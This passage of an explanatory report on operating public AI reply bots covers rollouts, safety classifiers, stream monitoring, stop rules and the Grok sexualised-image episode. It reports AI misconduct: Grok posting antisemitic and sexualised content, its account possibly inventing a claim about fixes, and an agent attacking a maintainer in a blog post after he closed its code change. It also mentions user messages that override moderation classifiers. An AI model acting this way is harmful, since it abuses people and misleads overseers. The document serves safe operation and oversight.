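People will still read the failures published during a canary, although ninety toxic posts are far fewer than the 1,900 or so that a full release with the same fault would produce in 16 hours. The operator can reduce the number of toxic posts by first running the new configuration on live requests without publishing its replies. This shows how the bot copes with current threads and search results, though not how people react to it. Anthropic plans staged rollouts for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, along with "soak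 periods", in which a change has to run for a while before it goes further.

### When the backup has no filter

The configuration also includes what the software does when part of it breaks. *Nothing, Forever* was an endless AI-generated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* on the streaming site Twitch. Software wrote and broadcast its dialogue without a person approving each line, though it was not a reply bot. In February 2023 its main character, Larry, made transphobic remarks during a stand-up routine, and Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks.

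The show's maker, Mismatch Media, had been using Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When Davinci began to fail, viewers saw empty rooms, and the team switched to the less sophisticated Curie to keep the show running. The team blamed the switch for the offensive text, but gave two accounts of what went wrong with the moderation. In an email that TheGamer quotes, co-creator Skyler Hartle wrote that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie". In a later statement, which Peters quotes in *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*, the team admitted it had "mistakenly believed" it was using OpenAI's moderation system.

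The later statement confirms that the makers had counted on moderation they did not have, but it does not establish that the switch removed it. Engadget's *The AI Seinfeld show 'Nothing, Forever' is back on Twitch* reports that the team thought the moderation was still active after the change, and 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’: AI Seinfeld Fans Say It's Jumped the Shark* refers to a "fallback system" without moderation. Both suggest that the main system had some. But the show may never have had any, in which case Davinci had written fewer offensive lines and the switch exposed an existing gap.

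A simple test would have found the gap in either case. Testers send prohibited text through every route, including the backup, and check that none of it gets out. Mismatch did test its new moderation before the show returned. Hartle told Peters that the team was looking for false negatives, offensive lines that the filter had let through. He said the results looked good so far but would not promise that the system was reliable. According to Shacknews' *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitter over transphobic jokes*, the team also looked into adding a second moderation system in case the first failed.

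A backup model should pass the same checks as the main one, and it should be checked together with its own prompt and filters. If no approved backup is available, or if the filter stops working, the bot should post nothing. Few people suffer if a reply bot ignores their questions for an hour, whereas a livestream loses its audience when the screen goes blank. xAI states in the Grok 4.6 card that it never silently falls back to other models. This promise is useful, but xAI made it before the model was available on X.

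### Urgent fixes

A company whose bot is praising Hitler cannot wait a day for a canary release, so it needs an emergency procedure. If that procedure allowed any urgent change, staff would soon use it to avoid the checks. The operator can limit it to two kinds of change. One person on duty may restore the last complete version that passed the checks, or may tighten the limits on the current version by making the filter stricter, switching off search, reducing the number of replies or stopping the bot. New instructions, new models and looser filters must still pass the normal checks.

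Barring new instructions from the emergency path makes sense because one written in a hurry may not work, as Musk found when he tried to fix Grok through its prompt after the July failure. But a strict version of this rule would have forbidden OpenAI's quick prompt edit to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, leaving users with the flattering model until the rollback was complete.

An operator can mostly avoid this choice by keeping the previous version ready to restore within minutes. If that isn't possible, a second person can approve the wording by phone while the tests run, which takes about 15 minutes for 3,300 test replies at @grok's normal speed.

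Emergency changes can also do harm. A stricter filter may block accurate replies about the Holocaust along with denials of it, and an older version may have its own faults. A second person should review each emergency change within a day and decide whether to keep it.

Outside emergencies, the delay is modest. At @grok's volume, 30,000 tests and a 5% canary of 10,000 replies would take about 18 hours, plus time for people to review the results. Few changes to a bot's tone or opinions are too urgent to wait that long.

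## How can a chatbot's posts be monitored and filtered as they appear?

Even a well-tested bot will encounter threads that its testers didn't anticipate, so the operator also needs controls that work while the bot is posting. The operator can step in at five points.

| Point of control | Delay | Main cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the request and thread | Usually under a second | One classifier run per request | A harmless question that gets a hateful answer |
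| Checking the draft before posting | Up to several seconds | One classifier run per reply, more if the classifier reasons at length | Coded hate, or a reply that is hateful only in its thread |
| Holding risky drafts for a person | Minutes to hours | Reviewers' time | Anything the classifier did not flag |
| Sampling published posts | None for the user, but readers see the post first | Reviewers' time, fixed in advance | Rare failures |
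| Acting on user reports | None for the user, but somebody has to see the post and object | Sorting real complaints from malicious ones | Posts whose few readers agree with them |

The delays are rough estimates. Checking the draft reply matters most, because an innocent-looking request can still get a harmful reply. In May 2025, @grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to questions about baseball and dogs, which a filter that checked only requests would have let through.

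A reply bot has time to check each post before publishing it. @grok already takes minutes to reply, so a few more seconds would hardly matter. Checking is harder for private assistants because they show text while the model is still writing. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each fragment as it appears, so the operator can stop an answer halfway, but it is somewhat less accurate than the version that reads the finished text. A reply bot publishes its whole text at once, so its operator can use the more accurate version.

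### How a classifier applies a written policy

Older classifiers enforce a policy without being given its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier learns to imitate their decisions. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. Newer classifiers take the policy as input along with the post, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy's text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and staff can read that reasoning when a decision looks odd.

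The classifier that Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) present in *Shieldstral* skips the reasoning to save time. It receives an instruction about how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the post. It then calculates one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and the software turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

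By default, the post counts as a violation of the policy if $s$ reaches 0.5. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones.

Researchers measure both kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

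The wording of the policy affects these scores. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models either short definitions of the labels used by the social network Bluesky or detailed rules with exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one public set of user requests, the largest version scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a classifier's definition of harm matches the benchmark's, which may not be the operator's.

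### Why extremist content is hard to detect

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments use but some critics consider too broad on Israel. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.66. If its precision and recall were equal, about a third of its flags would be wrong and it would miss about a third of the antisemitic tweets. Reaching that score took 30 runs per tweet with a majority vote, which would be expensive for a bot that posts often.

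A list of steps in the prompt helped more than a longer definition of antisemitism. The steps were to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, and to ask whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. Adding examples to the definition made some models worse when the prompt lacked these steps.

Patel and colleagues then read 260 tweets that all eight models had misjudged in the same way. Offensive tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of the errors, quotations and news reports for 25%, and opinions for 21%. The models flagged a typo that had turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, as well as a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

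Coded language causes filters to miss hateful posts. "Every damn time", which @grok wrote about a Jewish surname in July 2025, contains no slur and would be harmless in a complaint about a late bus. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, describes earlier work in which a model explained such dog whistles better when the prompt defined the term. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models recognised more implicit hate when the definition mentioned coded language, irony and sarcasm. These additions to the prompt take little effort, but they may not help with phrases that extremists coined recently.

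Quotation is a particular problem for a fact-checking bot, because it often has to repeat a false claim to deny it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. It penalised the quoted words even though its written explanations identified them as quotations.

Other replies are hateful only in context. "Yes, exactly" is harmless in reply to a weather forecast but not in reply to a call for deportations. In the antisemitism study, annotators could look at replies, images and links, while the models read only the tweet, and some of the models' explanations included requests for more context. Giving the classifier the thread as well as the draft would supply more context, but it may then flag a decent reply because the thread is vile. A user can also post instructions to the classifier, such as an order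 to approve whatever follows.

OpenAI's tests suggest that user messages can sometimes override the standing instructions of its gpt-oss-safeguard models. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the smaller model passed only 51% of tests in which a message tried to do this, and the larger one passed 73%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so the rates may differ when they are used as classifiers.

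### Results on ordinary posts

Developers usually test classifiers on sets with many harmful posts. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a more realistic set of 1,000 posts drawn at random from Bluesky. Their annotators judged 2.7% of these unsafe, a category that covers pornography and violence as well as hate. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the same model with the same policy had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.97.

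| Classifier | How it decides | Benchmark F1 | Precision and recall on random Bluesky posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 or 120 billion weights | Reads a policy and reasons | 82.9% on OpenAI's public moderation set (OpenAI's test) | Not tested |
| Shieldstral, 3 billion | Answers a yes-or-no question | 84.9%, average over text sets (developers' test) | 0.07 and 0.96 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | Chooses safe, controversial or unsafe | 83.7%, average for English answers, using the better mode for each set (developers' test) | Not tested |
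| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | Applies Meta's fixed list of harms | 67.5%, same sets (Qwen Team's test) | 0.09 and 0.42 |

Shieldstral caught nearly all the unsafe posts but flagged 34% of the random posts, a poor result for the model with the highest benchmark figure in the table. It was tested with Bluesky's long policy, however, and may do better with one narrow question at a time. Both specialised classifiers had lower precision than the general models they were built from. The random set contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so the recall figures are imprecise. People wrote most or all of the posts, and none of these studies tested the classifiers on a public bot's replies.

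Accuracy also varies by language. In the Qwen Team's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4% on English answers and 46.8% on Arabic ones, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored about 79% on both. An operator whose users mostly write in languages other than English, as @grok's did in spring 2025, could choose the wrong classifier by comparing only English scores.

### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful replies are so rare that even a good filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a bot drafts 1,000,000 replies a day and 0.09% of them are harmful, the share that a toxicity tool flagged in @GrokSet, mainly for crude language. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 900 harmful drafts, it catches 855 and misses 45. It also flags about 9,990 of the 999,100 harmless drafts. The share of flags that are right is

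$$\frac{855}{855 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

If a person spends 30 seconds on each of these 10,845 flags, reviewing them takes about 90 hours a day. With six hours of reading per shift, the operator needs 15 reviewers on duty every day, which requires 21 employees working five days a week. If each flag takes two minutes because reviewers also read the thread, the operator needs about 84 employees. For comparison, xAI's safety team had between two and six people in 2025, according to former employees.

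The assumed filter is better than anything in the Bluesky test. Gemini's results there imply that it flagged about 1.5% of safe posts. With that rate and its recall of 0.67, Gemini would catch about 600 of the 900 harmful drafts but also flag about 15,000 harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model to judge it. In some recent launches, this reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. Suppose a second check on the 10,845 flags kept 95% of the harmful drafts and only 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have about 1,800 drafts to read, which would take 15 hours, and 45% of these would be harmful. However, the system would miss about 43 more harmful drafts. The second check would also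 remove fewer false alarms if both models made the same mistakes, for instance about quotations.

A large model could also check every draft. Gemma 4, the best open model in the Bluesky test, handled about 49 posts with images per minute under the full policy, so five copies could keep up with @grok's average of 218 replies per minute. Gemini cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts. At that price, checking @grok's 314,000 daily replies would cost about $3,800 a day, and probably less for replies without images.

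The operator can drop a flagged draft or have the model write another one, instead of holding every flagged draft for a person to review. Dropping a draft does less harm than deleting a person's post, because the person who asked loses only an answer, and X already left about 38% of mentions unanswered in 2025. Holding makes more sense when a reply is both risky and useful, such as a fact-check of a rumour about a terrorist attack.

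Human review can also leave some languages with very little protection. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated the usual arrangement for tweets, in which software selects posts for moderators to judge. With as many moderators as platforms reported having, the system meaningfully reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". The study also found that software alone would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate.

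### Sampling and reports

Random sampling rarely finds the posts that a filter misses. In the example, 45 harmful replies remain among about 989,000 published ones. A reviewer who spends each workday reading 1,000 random replies will find a harmful one about every three weeks. Sampling can still reveal larger failures. If a fault makes 1% of published replies hateful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them.

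Reviewers can find more harmful replies by reading more of those likely to be harmful: replies that scored just below the filter's threshold, are in hostile threads or are spreading quickly. To estimate the overall rate from such a sample, they have to weight each reply by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. If they read one in ten replies from a group, for example, each harmful reply they find there counts as ten.

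User reports are inexpensive and come from people who know the language and the thread. But the median @grok reply had 20 views, which means many bad replies will go unreported, and the person who provoked one is unlikely to report it. Organised groups can also report accurate answers they dislike. The operator can deal with widely viewed posts first and give a few reports from unconnected accounts more weight than many from connected ones.

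### Watching the whole stream

Some faults can't be detected from a single post. A reply about killings on South African farms can be polite and even accurate, so a hate-speech classifier may not flag it. In May 2025, the sign of a fault was that the subject came up in so many replies.

Counting how often a bot mentions a subject would expose this. Suppose 0.1% of its replies normally mention South Africa. At 218 replies a minute, that is about one mention every five minutes. If a bad instruction puts the subject into one reply in ten, the bot will mention it about 22 times a minute. An alarm set at five mentions in one minute would go off almost immediately, while chance alone would trigger it about once in 200 days. An operator that watched 1,000 equally common subjects this way would get about five false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check.

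A real event in South Africa would also set off the alarm. To avoid such false alarms, the software can count only replies that mention a subject when nothing else in the thread does. It would then count a reply that brings up South Africa under a picture of a dog, but not an answer to a question about a South African election.

Repeated phrases are another warning sign. Members of Congress counted one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in a single hour of Grok's posts in July 2025. Software that counts every sequence of three or four words and lists the fastest-growing ones would rank a phrase repeated word for word near the top, even if no classifier recognized it.

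The operator should also compare the share of drafts flagged before and after every configuration change. Even when about 92% of a filter's flags are wrong, this comparison can reveal a rise in harmful drafts, because the rate of false alarms stays fairly constant. At 1,000,000 replies a day, the filter in the example flags about 450 drafts an hour. If a new prompt makes harmful drafts ten times as common, the filter flags about 770 an hour, and chance would rarely change the count by more than 60. The count has to include drafts that the filter blocked, because if it blocks most of the bad replies, the fault that produced them may not be visible in the published ones.

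These counts miss a single terrible post, and they also miss slow changes if the software keeps updating its baseline. Comparing each week with a fixed earlier month, as well as with the previous week, helps catch slow changes.

### Images that nobody has seen before

Platforms find known images of child abuse by comparing the hash of every new file with a list of hashes of illegal images. A hash is a short code that changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. A specialist organisation first confirms that an image is illegal and calculates its hash.

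Hash matching finds copies of images already on a list, so it will normally miss an image that a bot has just generated, even if the picture is plainly illegal. It will also normally miss the result when a bot undresses someone in an ordinary holiday photograph, because the original was legal and nobody had a reason to list it.

The operator therefore needs a classifier that judges what a picture shows, along with checks on the request and any photograph the user supplies. OpenAI checks images and videos during generation and blocks unsafe ones before they are finished. Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three public image tests, compared with 77.6% for the next-best classifier. Those tests cover unsafe images in general, so they are weak evidence of how well a classifier makes the hardest judgment here, whether a generated person looks like a child. Once staff have confirmed that a generated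 image is illegal, the operator can at least use its hash to block reposts.

### What a strict filter blocks by mistake

In the worked example, the filter blocks about twelve harmless drafts for every harmful one. Blocking them all is worthwhile if one published hateful reply does more harm than twelve unanswered questions, which seems likely for a bot that answers strangers on X. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equal, and filters make more mistakes about some people than others.

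Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves, often with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it for conversations with AI, not social media posts.

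When Chance and Chang changed the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, the model's F1 for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This gain overstates the improvement, because the model had become more lenient and also gave real abuse lower scores. Two other models performed worse when the prompt explained the difference between reclaimed language and abuse.

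*Same Sentence, Different Construct* found a similar gap. The model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups, so much of the gap came from the choice of examples. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, also lists African American English among the causes of false alarms.

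For a reply bot, most of this harm arises when the operator screens requests. A Black user who writes to friends in their usual way and tags the bot may get no answer, and will not know why. Screening the bot's drafts does less of this harm, because a bot belongs to no community that could reclaim a slur and can nearly always answer without one. It makes sense to be lenient with users' words and strict with the bot's, except when the bot is quoting or translating.

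Discussion of extremism needs similar care, since a bot that cannot mention Nazi slogans cannot explain why they are false or dangerous. The test by Majumdar and colleagues included 1,000 safe posts from news organisations, universities, governments and charities. Given the full policy, the four leading general models flagged none of these, but Shieldstral flagged about 7%, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% under its own rules. Reviewers should therefore sample blocked drafts too, and record separate error rates for each language, posts in minority dialects, and questions about history and current extremism.

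## What should an operator do once a chatbot is posting harmful content?

Even good monitoring only alerts the operator to a problem, and somebody then has to decide whether to stop the bot. In January 2026, X took more than a week to restrict @grok's image editing after the bot began posting huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children.

### When to stop, and who decides

Staff should agree on triggers in advance, because a bot can be at its most popular while it is failing, and a manager who has to choose a threshold then will be tempted to set it high. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, quotes a 6 January post by Nikita Bier, X's head of product, saying that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention sexualized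 images, but people were flooding @grok with requests for them at the time.

A set of triggers might look like this:

| Signal | First action | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed sexual image of an apparent child | Switch off image functions on the platform, in the app and on the website | Anyone on the safety shift |
| Abusive drafts at several times their usual rate | Restore the last safe version, and stop the bot if the rate stays high | The engineer on duty |
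| Several credible outside reports of the same fault | Suspend the function concerned while staff check | Anyone on the safety shift |
| Filter or monitoring out of action | Stop posting | The software, automatically |

One person should be able to stop the bot, but restarting it should require two, because a mistaken restart would publish more abuse. The owner can still overrule the staff, and in Grok's case the owner, Elon Musk, was promoting the image-editing feature. Interest in it surged on 31 December, when he shared a picture the bot had made of him in a bikini. A written rule for when to stop the bot would not have bound him, but he would have had to leave a record of overriding it.

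### What to do, and in what order

The operator should stop the bot first, because otherwise it will keep posting while staff work on the problem. If a recent change caused the fault, the operator can then restore the previous version. A rollback doesn't help when a feature causes harm while working as designed, so the operator has to withdraw that feature.

Staff should save the harmful posts before taking them down, along with the request, the thread, any search results, the configuration's version number and the number of views. Outsiders' records proved valuable in the case of Grok's images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, had collected more than 4 million links to the images and later gave the Canadian Center for Child Protection access to them. *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*, a later New York Times investigation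 carried by The Indian Express, reports that the Canadian centre found 65 instances in which Grok had created sexualised or exploitative images of children. Users had also prompted the bot to edit clothed photographs of known abuse victims. Possessing such images can be a crime, so the operator should report them to the authorities and securely store only what the law requires it to keep.

Deleting a post may leave the picture online. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) found on 15 January that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X. People could still open some removed images through their direct web addresses. The operator therefore has to delete the post, the image file and its copies, and block new uploads of the image.

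Next, staff should remove the harmful posts, and any posts that repeat them, from everything the bot can search. Otherwise the bot may retrieve its own words in a later search, as Grok 4 did with the "MechaHitler" meme.

People shown in a bot's harmful images may not know the images exist. When someone asks a bot to edit a photograph in a thread, the software can identify the account that posted the photograph, so the operator can usually notify that account. The operator also needs a contact form for people who have no account. The notice should explain what the bot published, how long it was online and how to report copies elsewhere.

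Before the operator brings the bot back online, people who did not build the fix should repeat the requests that caused the failure and try new ones. The operator can then restore functions in stages, starting with text replies and leaving edits to images of real people until last, if it restores them at all.

Finally, the operator should publish the cause of the fault, when it began and ended, how many posts it affected, and test results from before and after the fix. X announced new restrictions after the image episode, but an announcement gives outsiders little to check. In June 2026, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the restrictions worked.

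### How the image episode unfolded

xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users in December 2025 despite the reported warnings from X's safety teams, according to a complaint by the state of Virginia described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 images that @grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% contained people in minimal attire, 81% of whom presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, a figure that isn't limited to sexualised images.

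After Musk's post, users requested far more images from @grok, which published more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 31 December, the AI-detection company Copyleaks was already estimating that roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute was appearing in the stream it observed, according to Indicator.

An operator should issue statements through a channel that the faulty bot cannot write to. In X's first official response, on Saturday 3 January, the company blamed users who prompted Grok to create illegal material, threatened to suspend them and offered no fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Yet Grok's own account had already posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing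 women and children's images* (2026) reports. Readers could not tell whether an employee had written this or the model had made it up. Journalists who asked X about the problem initially received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

X then limited image generation and editing on the platform to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, while Fortune (2026) reports that the Grok account announced it on 9 January. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also blocked users from generating such pictures, but only where they were illegal.

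The company says it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse. That is hard to accept for the first week of January, since X was already answering complaints on the 3rd. The New York Times estimates that @grok published an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge. At that rate, switching off image editing on the evening of 3 January would have prevented about a million of them by the 8th.

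### How many images were there?

CCDH put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from all the images that Grok had posted on X and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, then scaled these up:

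$$\hat{T} = N \times \frac{k}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of images posted, $n$ the size of the sample and $k$ the number of sampled images of a given kind. CCDH's totals imply an $N$ of about 4.62 million. This gives 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appeared to show children.

With such a large sample, chance could have shifted the first figure by only about 1%. The second is based on 101 images, so chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age also add uncertainty. If CCDH mistook one in every thousand sexualised adults for a child, about 13 of the 101 images would actually show adults. Any children it mistook for adults would raise the true figure.

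The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by eye. They put the share of sexualised images of women at 41% or more and applied it to the nine-day total.

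The different periods explain little of the 1.2 million gap between the estimates. Applying CCDH's 65% to the Times' 4.4 million images would still give about 2.9 million, so most of the gap must come from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone shown in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The Times counted only women and chose a cautious figure. Both totals count images rather than victims. One person may appear in hundreds of images, and CCDH's definition would include a user who asked for a swimsuit picture of himself.

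Writers have sometimes treated the estimate for children as a legal finding. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, states that users generated and spread "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH estimated how many images "appear to depict children", in the words of an AFP report reproduced by LexisNexis. It did not establish anyone's age or check each image against a country's law, and a bikini picture of a child may be illegal in one country but not another. The Canadian centre's 65 cases are stronger evidence that Grok produced exploitative images of children, because specialists identified them and some of the children were known victims. They are weak evidence of the total, because the centre made only spot checks.

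### Do partial restrictions work?

**Charging for the feature** reduced the number of images but didn't stop the abuse. Futurism points out that paying users could still use the bot to undress people in images, while the website still made explicit images for free. Before the surge, @grok was posting about 35,000 images a day. If charging had brought it back to that level and half the images still showed people in minimal attire, it would have posted more than 17,000 of those a day. Payment details might help to identify abusers, but Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Charging also gives the company income from the misuse, as Virginia alleges in its lawsuit. Limiting the feature to paying users may be defensible as a stopgap for an hour while engineers switch it off.

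**Blocking by country** helps a company comply with local law, but the block depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. A user in a country without a ban can still target a woman in a country with one, and her neighbours may see the result on X.

Users can easily get around **blocks on particular words or garments**. Conger and colleagues found that after mid-January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still depicted them in other close-fitting clothes. The operator has to judge the finished picture and whether it shows a real person, whatever words the user chose.

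**A limited mode**, such as text replies without image editing, is the most promising of these because the operator removes a function instead of trying to predict every misuse of it. X came closest when it restricted editing on the Grok account. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. That was just before X's announcement or on the same day, so X had probably already tightened its filters without saying so. The fall may also reflect different requests from paying users.

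The improvement didn't extend to Grok's app and website, which X's restrictions left out. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the changes, often warning it that the person in the photograph had not consented. According to figures relayed by the security company Malwarebytes, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and to 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which suggests that better safeguards were technically possible. The tests mostly show what a determined user could obtain in private. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters found the public account was no longer producing such images in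 the same numbers.

In June, Wired still found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some disappeared after Wired asked about them.

### How long did containment take?

| Failure | First harmful posts | What stopped them | Time taken |
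|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Within hours of release | Microsoft took the bot offline | Less than 24 hours from release |
| Grok, May 2025 | 14 May, after an edit at about 3:15 a.m. | xAI restored the earlier prompt | Not published; xAI explained the fault a day later |
| Grok, July 2025 | After an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July | xAI switched the bot off | About 16 hours |
| Grok's images on X | By 31 December 2025 at the latest | Paid access, then a block on editing | About 8 days to the first limit, 14 to the announced block |
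| Grok's images in the app and on the website | By early January 2026 | Nothing fully effective by June | More than five months |

The times depend on the starting point chosen. That failure lasted about two days if it began with the reply about Jewish executives that the press reported on 6 July 2025. For the images, 25 December would also be a reasonable starting date, because AI Forensics' first sample begins then.

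Outsiders spotted every one of these failures quickly, so slow detection does not explain the difference. Microsoft and xAI ended the antisemitic posts by switching their bots off. In the image case, X kept the bot running and gradually restricted what it would do. The earlier failures were clearly malfunctions that nobody at either company wanted to defend. Image editing was a popular new feature working much as designed, and X at first blamed users for the abuse. A company that blames only its users will suspend accounts before it considers stopping its bot. Four failures, three of them from one developer, cannot prove this explanation, but they suggest that operators should write stop rules for successful features as well as broken ones.

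### Who can stop a bot that the platform does not run?

X could have switched @grok off at any time, but when a private individual runs an agent, it may not be known who can switch it off. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change on GitHub to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project required a human to be involved in new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported.

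Shambaugh describes the incident himself in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By this account, the operator typically answered the agent's questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me" and did not read the attack before the agent posted it. The agent had instructions not to "stand down" if it was right, and it could edit them itself.

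Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. It is clearer that the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

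That leaves the platform, which has several options. One is to limit accounts, for instance by capping how often a new one can post or pausing any that stays active around the clock. Activity records in The Shamblog show that MJ Rathbun worked for 59 hours without a long break, at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack on Shambaugh eight hours in, so a rule that paused accounts after 24 hours would not have prevented the attack, though it would have cut short what followed.

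Labels that mark an account as automated would help readers judge what they see. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. But a label would not have corrected the agent's claims, and labels can be wrong. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

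A platform could go further by letting automated accounts post only if a person has privately confirmed their identity to the platform and given a contact who answers. When an agent causes harm, the platform could reach that person and suspend all of their agents at once. Shambaugh calls for rules like these, along with legal liability for operators. Such rules would burden hobbyists who run harmless bots, and a dishonest operator could evade them by running an agent through an ordinary account. Platforms would therefore still need to act on complaints from people who have never dealt with the operator.

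An operator should save its bot's posts as a record, and suspending an account is better than deleting it for the same reason. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record.

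## Can outsiders check what a chatbot has been told and how it behaves?

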